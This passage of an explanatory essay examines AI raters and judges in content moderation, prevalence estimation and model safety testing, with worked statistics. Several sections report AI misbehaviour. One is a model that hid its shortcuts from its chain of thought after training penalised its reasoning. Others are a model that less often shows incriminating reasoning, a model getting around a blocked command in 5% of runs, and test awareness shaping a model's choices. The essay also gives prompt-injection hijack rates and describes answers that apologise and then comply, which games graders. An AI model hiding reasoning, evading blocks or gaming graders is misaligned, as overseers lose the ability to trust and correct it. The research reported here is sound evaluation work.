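They conclude that the models are about as good as one non-expert and not yet as good as the experts. That is fair on accuracy, although three non-experts voting together beat every model. But the models make different kinds of errors. With a balanced prompt, they caught more violations than a person did but wrongly flagged far more acceptable images. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have flagged at least half of them. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. Between the two GPT-5 rows, a change of wording cut false positives by 17 points and sensitivity by 24. Pinterest values this flexibility because changing a prompt takes seconds and retraining a global workforce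 is slow.

These are single models from 2025, whereas Pinterest's production systems combine several, and current models may well do better. However, this test cannot show that a model is more accurate than the experts, because it uses their labels as the standard. The experts would score 100%, so they are not listed in the table, and a model loses marks wherever it differs from them, even where the experts made a mistake.

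The false positive rates were also measured on an unusual set of images. The published differences are consistent only if about 58% of the images violate policy, and the experts chose many of the others because they were edge cases. The same model should wrongly flag a much smaller share of images on the live site, where nearly everything is plainly harmless.

### Measuring prevalence every day

Prevalence is the share of views that went to violating content. Pinterest used to measure it monthly or quarterly by having people label samples. It now measures prevalence daily, using a language model to label the samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

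The first is to draw a sample. If violations are rare, a purely random sample contains hardly any, so the system favours images that many people saw and that Pinterest's safety classifiers consider risky. It then undoes this preference in the arithmetic. Let C be an image's views, p its chance of selection on each draw, and Y its label, 1 for violating and 0 for acceptable. The estimate is

prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

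where both sums run over the sample. An image that was ten times likelier to enter the sample because of its risk score counts a tenth as much. A wrong risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. At Pinterest, the method raised the share of violating images in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

Next, a language model reads the policy, looks at each image with its title and description, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Daily samples range from 10,000 to 100,000 images per policy. The system publishes the estimate with a 95% confidence interval and alerts a staff member if the weekly figure shifts by more than a set amount.

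The savings depend on the comparison. Dobi and colleagues report costs more than 10 times lower and labelling about 15 times faster than in a workflow with only human reviewers. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a 95% cut in the cost per thousand labels. Tian and colleagues report a saving of more than 30 times, but they compare against three people labelling every item.

Dobi and colleagues report that the model came within about 3.2% of human reviewers on accuracy and about 0.5% on F1, and they conclude that it performs on par with human review. GPT-4.1 has the same two figures in the golden-set results, where its false positive rate was 20 points higher than a person's. F1 doesn't show this gap because it doesn't count the acceptable items a rater correctly passes. Extra false positives have little effect in a set where more than half the items are violating, but on the live site, where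 violations are rare, they can make up most of what the rater flags.

In this pipeline, experts review the prompt and approve changes to prompts and policies. A new metric can't launch until the model reaches a minimum score on the experts' labels. Human reviewers check a random part of the sample each day, and whenever the team refreshes the golden set, it retests the model. The model does everything else, which also means fewer people have to look at disturbing images.

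Labelling more images automatically does not always help. According to Dobi and colleagues, daily swings in many policy areas come less from sampling than from label quality and changes in what people post. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the model's estimate but does not correct the model's mistakes.

### Correcting for label error

If a company knows how often its rater makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the result. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the rater's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The rater flags a share r of the violating views and a share f of the acceptable ones:

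measured = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (measured − f) / (r − f)

Statisticians developed this correction in the 1970s for medical screening tests, which have the same problem when a disease is rare. If a rater with 90% sensitivity flags 1.2% of views, the corrected estimate depends heavily on f.

| False positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.45% |
| 0.9% | 0.34% |
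| 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1.2% | 0% |

At a false positive rate of 1.0%, about five in six flagged views are false alarms. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the corrected figure only from 0.22% to 0.25%.

The company therefore needs to know f very precisely, which it can learn only by having people label acceptable items and counting how many the rater flags. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d, the number of items is

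n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / d²

With f at 1% and d at 0.1 percentage points, n is about 38,000. Even with that many labels, f could still be between 0.9% and 1.1%, and the table shows that the true prevalence could then be between 0.11% and 0.34%. If people instead labelled 38,000 randomly chosen views and the company estimated prevalence from those labels alone, the estimate would be 0.22% plus or minus 0.05 percentage points, an interval less than half as wide.

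The argument for using the model is that f can be reused. A company that labels 38,000 items once can correct its daily estimates for months, whereas the purely human method needs fresh labels for every estimate. But this works only while f stays the same. It can change whenever users post something new or the supplier updates the model, and it may also differ between kinds of content. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents an estimator that includes a judge's true and false positive rates, with an extension for judges that are more reliable on some kinds of output than on others.

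Pinterest leaves the correction out of its main metric to keep the metric simple, and monitors r and f separately. This is reasonable for following trends, since a constant f adds almost the same amount every day. But the uncorrected metric understates real changes. With the invented numbers above, if true prevalence doubled from 0.22% to 0.45%, the measured figure would rise only from 1.2% to 1.4%. A drift in f can also make prevalence appear to change when it hasn't. If f rose by 0.1 points and nothing else changed, the measured figure would rise by about 8%, which is more than the 5% to 6.5% changes that Pinterest designs its weekly alerts to detect.

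### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method estimates the rater's overall bias directly, without working out r and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, have the automated rater label a very large random sample, while people label a small random sample from the same population. The rater labels the small sample as well. The average gap between its labels and the human ones shows how far off it is, and the method subtracts that gap:

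estimate = (rater's average on the large sample) − (average of rater's label minus human label on the small sample)

Suppose 30% of posts are violating and the rater mislabels 10% of violating posts and 10% of acceptable ones. On the large sample, it flags 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. People then label 500 posts. Ignoring chance variation, they find 150 violations where the rater finds 170, a gap of 4 percentage points. Subtracting this gap from 34% gives the correct rate of 30%.

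The method also makes the human labels go further. If the company used the 500 human labels alone, the uncertainty would depend on how much the labels vary from post to post, a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With a practically unlimited supply of automated labels, it depends only on how much the gap varies. The gap is zero for 90% of posts and plus or minus 1 for the others, which gives a variance of 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984. The 500 labels are then worth

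500 × 0.21 / 0.0984 ≈ 1,070

labels, and the 95% confidence interval shrinks from plus or minus 4.0 points to plus or minus 2.7.

If the rater is poor, the gap can vary more than the labels do, in which case the company would get a better estimate by ignoring the rater. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the weight of the automated labels, down to zero if they are useless. In the example, the best weight is about 0.75, and the 500 expert labels then give as precise an estimate as about 1,250 would alone.

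Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about how good the rater is. The basic version of their method does require that both samples are drawn at random from the same population and that the rater was not trained on the labels used to test it. Pinterest's golden set would fail the first condition because the company deliberately fills it with unusual items. The daily random sample that goes to human reviewers is much better suited, if the company accounts for each item's chance of selection.

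A company also has to decide how many human labels to buy before it has any results. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that planners buy more than they need if they ignore the automated labels, and too few if they treat those labels as expert judgments. The paper provides formulas for the number needed. These reduce to the textbook formulas when the automated labels carry no information.

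### Why the savings have a limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many automated labels it uses.

In their setting, each of a model's answers deserves either a pass or a fail. Let b be the share that deserve a pass, a the share on which the judge's verdict is correct, and ρ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. They first show that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

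1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that if a is at least 0.5 and no greater than b, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the multiplier can't exceed 2.

For example, suppose that 950 of 1,000 answers are safe and 50 are unsafe, and that the judge is right 95% of the time, so it makes 50 mistakes. At best, it catches all 50 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 50 safe ones. Half of its flags are then wrong, and the multiplier is 1.9. If it instead misses 25 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 25 safe ones, its accuracy is still 95% and its count of unsafe answers is correct, but the multiplier is only 1.29. The company can't use the correct count because it can't know that the count is correct without the human labels.

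The proof assumes that items are drawn uniformly at random, that scores are pass or fail, and that the method uses only the scores, without modelling which prompts are harder. For judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. The most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. Where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than this limit allows. A judge that made a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluated could in principle multiply the value of human labels by up to 20.

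In their experiments, the multiplier mostly stayed below 2, often well below. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers. With pass-or-fail scores, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Those models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on their age. A developer testing its best new model will often have no better model to use as the judge.

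The same mathematics applies to platforms, which rate users' posts rather than a model's answers. Here, a is no greater than b when the rater makes mistakes at least as often as violations occur, which is true of nearly every rater when violations are rare. The rater in the prevalence example is wrong on about 1% of views, while only 0.22% are violating, and the formula gives a multiplier of 1.18. To measure that 0.22% to within a tenth of its value, the company would need about 170,000 human labels without the rater, or about 145,000 with unlimited ratings from it.

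A company can get the same precision from fewer labels if people label more of the posts that a classifier scores as risky and the company reweights the results, as Pinterest does. This gain comes mostly from choosing which posts people see. Even when Dorner and colleagues divided items into groups and sampled from each, they found that adding automated labels rarely more than doubled the value of the human ones.

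They also warn against relying on agreement rates. If a judge agrees with the correct scores 95% of the time, its estimate of a model's score can be off by 5 points in either direction, so it could rank two models wrongly even if they differ by almost 10 points. In one demonstration, the researchers used answers from GPT-4, which was right on 84% of MMLU questions, as the answer key. They then corrected more and more of another model's mistakes. The improved versions scored lower because some of the corrected answers contradicted GPT-4's wrong ones.

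### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A research team that pays people to label data often wants to know whether a model could take over. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out that no standard procedure existed for deciding this, and propose a statistical test that needs only a modest set of items labelled by people.

The test holds a model to the standard of the people it would replace. If three annotators have labelled the same posts, for example, the test leaves out each one in turn and checks whether that person or the model matches the other two better. If the model generally does at least as well as the person left out, replacing an annotator with it should not make the labels worse. This is fairer to the model than demanding perfect agreement, which the annotators do not reach among themselves. Calderon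 and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. Some models passed on some datasets. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones, and the prompting method made a difference.

Whether a model passes the test depends on who the annotators are. In the breastfeeding example, a model that shared the annotators' misunderstanding would pass easily, and one that applied the exemption correctly would do badly. The test is therefore most useful when experts provide the labels. It also can't replace the 38,000 items in the prevalence example, because a model can match people closely enough to replace one of them without anyone knowing its false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

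### When the human labels change

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. However, Meta explains on its March 2025 *Prevalence* page that the people who label its samples of views sometimes make mistakes, and that it may have two people review an item and a third settle disagreements.

In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says that prevalence "appeared to increase" because improvements to reviewer training and workflows affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The two ranges do not overlap, but they are 95% confidence intervals, which account only for sampling error and not for a change in what reviewers count as a violation.

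In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta had already attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training of the people who label the samples. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it reported an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram with no actual increase in views. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports increases in several categories on both platforms, which Meta again attributed largely to training and workflows.

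If the new labels are better and the content itself stayed the same, the old labels missed about a third of the nudity that reviewers now count. If an automated rater had flagged those posts a few months earlier, the flags would have looked like false positives. A third reviewer to settle disagreements would not have helped much if all three had taken the same training course.

Human labels also stop being an independent check if the annotators ask a language model for the answers. Annotators paid per item have a reason to do this, and a copied label looks the same as one they produced themselves. If the AI rater has a true false positive rate of 1.0% and annotators copy a fifth of the validation labels from it, the mistakes they copy are counted as correct answers. The measured false positive rate drops to 0.8%, and the corrected prevalence roughly doubles, from 0.22% to about 0.44%. Collecting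 more labels would not reveal the problem, because the copied share would stay the same and the confidence interval would shrink around the wrong number. Copying from a different model would do less damage, depending on how many mistakes the two models share.

Meta's labelling is changing again, and in March 2026 the company announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. The next one, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), shows adult nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, and it may well be right. But in presenting the figure it does not state whether AI also labelled the samples, and a labeller that missed more nudity would also lower the figure. Meta could settle this by having trained reviewers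 label a random part of the 2026 sample and publishing both sets of results.

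## AI raters in the training and testing of models

An automated rater's mistakes do more lasting damage in training than in moderation, where each one affects a single post. The developer trains the model to produce whatever the rater scores highly, so if the rater scores answers as safer when they include an apology, the model may learn to apologise and then give the harmful answer anyway.

### Constitutional AI

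Developers first used people's labels to teach chatbots to avoid harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *preference model* learns from tens of thousands of these choices to give any answer a score, usually by fitting the scores s so that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores mean that a person is equally likely to choose either answer, and a 2-point lead means an 88% chance that they choose the higher-scoring one. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Even in RLHF, then, the chatbot learns directly from a model's ratings and only indirectly from human choices.

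Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, removed the human choices about harm as well. In their method, developed at Anthropic, human guidance on harm comes from about ten plain-language principles, which the researchers picked fairly informally, and a few worked examples.

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complies with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to criticise its answer under one of the principles and rewrite it. The new answer calls hacking the wifi an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers repeat this cycle with randomly drawn principles, then train a fresh model on the final versions.

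In the second stage, an AI takes over the comparisons. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A model receives both answers as a multiple-choice question with a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The researchers train a preference model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then use its scores to train the chatbot.

In comparisons of the finished chatbots, crowdworkers preferred this one to earlier versions trained on human labels for harmlessness. However, the crowdworkers had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the method was partly meant to reduce evasiveness. The earlier chatbots were evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts during training.

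People still wrote the principles and the harmful prompts, provided the helpfulness labels, and judged the result. Their judgment of the result was an independent check on the AI's harm ratings because it did not use those ratings.

Bai and colleagues also argue that the method is more transparent, because people can read ten principles but cannot summarise tens of thousands of labels. The principles are readable, but much depends on how the model interprets them. For example, an instruction to choose the less harmful answer does not specify what counts as harm. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automating more of the supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

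### Grading one small question at a time

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tried to give the AI rater less discretion. The OpenAI team had seen human annotators fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. For example, when ranking answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured answers that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

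The team broke the desired behaviour into *propositions*, statements about an answer that are either true or false. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user for asking, or that it provides at least part of what the user asked for. Rules then rank the combinations. If the model should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal ranks highest, a moralising refusal ranks lower, and an answer that complies ranks lowest. A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true. The total reward is

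R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R_helpful is the score from a preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the team had a model write answers of known quality, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one that complied, so nobody had to rank them by hand.

In an invented example, refusing has a weight of +1 and complying a weight of −3, and the helpfulness score is 2 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. If the grader classifies both correctly, the harmful answer gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the refusal gets 0 + 1 = 1, so training favours refusing. But an answer might open with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and then give the harmful instructions anyway. If the grader counts the opening as a refusal and assigns compliance a probability of 0.2, this answer gets 2 + 1 − (0.2 × 3) = 2.4. That is higher than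 the real refusal's score, so training will produce more answers like it.

The grader therefore has to be accurate, and making it so required human labels. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers themselves, whereas an earlier rule-based system, Sparrow, had used more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people. The team then adjusted the grader's prompts by hand until its verdicts matched their labels. The grader's average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest. The team measured this on the answers they had used to adjust the prompts, so accuracy on new answers was probably lower.

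On an F1 score that combines safety and usefulness, the rule-based chatbot reached 97.1, a version trained on human safety labels 91.7, and a version trained only to be helpful 95.8. The human-labelled version was about as safe as the rule-based one, but it refused too many harmless requests. The instructions given to the human raters may explain this more than the raters themselves do. Breaking the policy into small yes-or-no questions for them might have closed some of the gap.

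### Ratings in the 2026 system cards

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that its safety results come from "automated evaluations and not human evaluation or red teaming". Red teaming means having testers try to make a model misbehave. The card reports the results as percentage changes, not levels. A grader's mistakes would mostly cancel out in such a comparison if it made the same share of them on every model, but not if it reacts to a model's style, which usually differs between a new model and the last one.

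The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the share of difficult conversations in which the model's answers and actions stay within policy. OpenAI built the set from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns against comparing these scores with those in earlier cards, since its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. Readers can therefore compare models only within the same table.

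People supplied some of the hard requests through red teaming, and models wrote others. Attacker models generated a fixed set of prompts designed to get past the model's safety training, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. In the mental-health tests, simulated users hold long conversations with the model. A developer can now have one model write the request, another answer it and a third grade the answer.

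OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and judged the model's conduct from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information, so some of the drop could come from misconduct that no longer shows up there. Astra also did better in tests of its actions, so the improvement is probably real, though 53% may overstate it. When a second model had blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did.

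Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful to a rater. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A rater that read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

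Tests that a model recognises as tests pose a similar problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes how Anthropic looks for this. An investigator examines each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Even a perfect grader can't measure this change, because it grades only what the model did in the test.

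People still do some of the checking. OpenAI monitors its internal use of Astra with a system that pages staff, who can stop a task. The outside company Gray Swan tested how easily instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack the model. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in about 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, including for chemical and biological risks. METR, a group of AI safety researchers, tested how far Claude models could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of low risk.

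The overall conclusions also require judgment, because no grader's score can settle them. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations came to light.

### An apology can change the verdict

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether language models used as judges rate the safety of an answer or its tone. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. Various models answered them, and three people labelled each of the 2,303 resulting pairs of answers. Eleven language models then served as judges.

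In the first test, the researchers paired each answer with a copy altered in a way irrelevant to safety. One answer consisted of ten tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with chemicals. In the copy, the same tweets followed an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The two are equally unsafe, so the right verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the altered copy, minus the percentage in which it preferred the original.

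In the second, more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two different models. The researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers to see how much its win rate changed.

| Judge | Preference for the apology, same answer | Change in win rate, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
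| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The order of the answers mattered even more in the realistic test, with a swing of up to 29 points. A developer can correct for this by running every comparison in both orders. The effect of apologies is harder to correct for, because real refusals also contain them and the developer can't simply strip them out.

The judges agreed with the majority human label 62% to 71% of the time, but less than 60% on self-harm. The annotators had a detailed rubric and training that the judges did not get, so part of this disagreement may again come from the instructions. Larger judges agreed with people more often but were not consistently better at resisting the irrelevant changes. A company that chose its judge by agreement alone could therefore pick one that is easily misled by an apology.

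These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the effects may differ in size for current judges. The first test is easy to repeat, though, because the researchers know that the answer should be a tie and so need no human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, which is close to what Mu and colleagues did with their propositions.

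### Answers unlike those in the validation set

A developer usually validates an AI judge on a fixed set of answers, then uses it on answers from newer models that may write differently. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models had given in adversarial tests. Labels ranged from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. Hired labellers did most of the labelling. The researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments and found 95% agreement on whether the answer was harmful.

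Four specialised safety judges then averaged between 50% and 60% accuracy on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. One judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

A stricter or looser threshold would not have helped much. The researchers calculated how often one of the judges scored a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama's answers, it did so 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of test, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

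These figures cover only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers had people label only those to save time. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to rate, so the figures do not mean that the judges would get half of all answers wrong. The experiment mostly measured whether a second judge could tell the first judge's correct flags from its false alarms, and the judges could barely do this. The labels also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge that looked for usable instructions would have disagreed with some labels for that reason alone. All four judges were small by current standards, and one was built on Llama 2, a model from 2023.

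Newer general-purpose judges have a different weakness, which is that they can disagree widely when the harm is less obvious. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges rated 56 questions on violence and other obvious harms, and 300 on automated decisions or on advice in regulated fields such as finance. They mostly agreed that the first group was not safe. In the second group, Llama 3.3 called 81% of the questions safe and Gemma 3 only 13%, because Gemma put most of them in a middle category for questions with both good and bad uses.

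The judges also rated GPT-4o mini's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice, while the other judges passed most of them. When the researchers translated the questions and answers into five other languages, Haiku's safety verdicts matched across languages about 80% of the time for the second group and 94% for the first.

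Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no reference labels, so they could measure whether judges were consistent but not whether they were right. Haiku's ratings of financial advice are defensible, but so are the opposite ratings. The judges were given a general question about safety but no rule about regulated advice, so each applied its own. A developer would probably gain more from writing the missing rule than from using a better judge. The mismatches between languages are harder to defend, because the same judge was rating the same content.

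### The same answer, graded twice

A language model picks its next word at random according to a set of probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. If z is the model's raw score for a word, the word's probability at temperature T is proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose a grader's raw score for "pass" is 0.2 higher than for "fail". It will answer "pass" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.1, and it should always answer "pass" at 0.

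Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested whether the AI grader in the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute gives the same answer the same verdict each time. The software did not set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline answers got the less common verdict up to about half the time, the maximum possible for a pass-or-fail grader. Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts more consistent, but across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline answers still changed verdict, even when the grader had to choose its most likely word. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting.

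Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant saw the same effect and offer a partial explanation. Providers process requests in batches, and the composition of a batch can change which low-level routines run. The results then differ very slightly, but enough to flip a close verdict. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs at a temperature of 0, but the changes largely cancelled out, and the win rates of the models it was judging moved by less than 1 point.

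The grader's inconsistency therefore has fairly little effect on averages, but it can change whether a model meets a pass mark. Suppose a model must pass at least 190 of 200 test items before release. It always passes 185 and always fails 5, and the grader's verdict on the other 10 is a coin flip. The model will meet the standard in about 62% of runs. A developer who runs the test once and publishes the result is presenting a chance outcome as evidence about safety. Tamba recommends publishing how often the grader disagrees with itself alongside the score. This finding depends less than the others on the age of the models, because a newer grader will also have close decisions, though perhaps fewer.

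### Why a second AI rater can miss the same errors

A second rater helps only where its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose two raters are each wrong on 5% of 10,000 answers, or 500 each. If their errors are independent, the second is also wrong on 5% of the first one's 500 mistakes, or 25. It disagrees with the first on the other 475, and a person can settle those.

Researchers measure how far real raters depart from independence by applying the formula for Cohen's kappa to whether the raters are right or wrong on each answer. The result, k, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they make the same mistakes. For two raters who are each wrong 5% of the time, independence would give 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement. The table shows what happens to the first rater's 500 mistakes as k rises.

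| k | Mistakes both raters make | Mistakes the second rater exposes | How often the raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 475 | 90.5% |
| 0.4 | 215 | 285 | 94.3% |
| 0.8 | 405 | 95 | 98.1% |

Agreement between the two raters rises as the second becomes less useful. A company that tracked only agreement would see it rise from 90.5% to 98.1% and might conclude that its raters had improved, although each still made 500 mistakes.

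Errors can overlap even between raters with nothing in common, because some answers are harder to rate than others. Suppose 90% of the answers are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 41% error rate. Each rater is wrong 5% of the time overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both raters are wrong on about 169 of every 10,000 answers, nearly seven times the 25 expected if their errors were independent across all answers.

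AI raters have more in common than that. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure of shared errors to account for which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam-style questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how similar its answers were to the judge's.

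Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same series, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

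An AI judge can approve a chatbot's errors without recognising that the two models are related. If both have learned the false claim that two medicines are safe to take together, the chatbot will state it and the judge will mark it as correct. Using a judge from another company helps only if that company's model has not learned the same false claim. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the grader and the model in training both came from OpenAI.

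Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Their experiment used knowledge questions and open models from 2024, so it does not show how often today's safety graders make the same mistakes. The older safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did share mistakes. One judge, which was right 54% of the time overall, was right on only 17% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with a jury of three judges, chosen partly because they had opposing biases. The jury was generally less sensitive to irrelevant changes than the individual judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected it.

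### Human raters err too

Advocates of automation can fairly reply that people have the same faults. Annotators shared an assumption about American hotlines, and crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers until the chatbot became evasive. As the previous section described, people who have taken the same training course can misread a rule in the same way. Unlike models, they also tire over a shift. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the hired labellers disagreed with the researchers on about 5% of the assignments checked, although the researchers had written the scale and tested the labellers on it first.

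Judges have also improved. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, the largest grader was more than twice as accurate as the smallest. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, more capable judges gave marks that followed the models' real accuracy more closely. The 97-point preference for apologies and the near-chance results of the specialised judges may therefore not hold for the graders in use at the end of 2026.

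But more accurate raters are not necessarily better at catching each other's mistakes. Two raters that are each wrong on 2% of answers, with k at 0.8, are both wrong on about 161 answers in 10,000. Two raters that are each wrong on 5%, with independent mistakes, are both wrong on 25. The newer, more accurate pair is better if the company uses one rater alone, but worse if it relies on the second rater to catch what the first missed.

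The same arithmetic applies to a human check. A person who is wrong on 10% of answers is a worse rater than an AI that is wrong on 5%. But if their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 50 answers in 10,000, compared with 405 for two AI raters with k at 0.8. Even if the person's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the AI's, both are wrong on about 246.

The overlap between human and AI errors will vary by task. An AI rater trained on people's labels may have learned their mistakes too, and ordinary annotators would not catch these. A developer can check for such mistakes by having experts relabel a random sample of answers on which the AI raters agreed, because disagreement between raters will not reveal mistakes they share.

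## Cases on which people disagree

The error rates so far assume that every item has one correct label, which is doubtful for many items. In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 10,753 tweets that five trained people had each labelled as offensive or not. All five agreed on only 42% of the tweets, and on 28% they split three to two.

A platform still has to leave each tweet up or take it down, and a prescriptive guideline can bring raters to one answer. But whoever writes that guideline, or picks the labels for testing a model, needs to know why people disagreed.

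### Mistakes, unclear rules and different views

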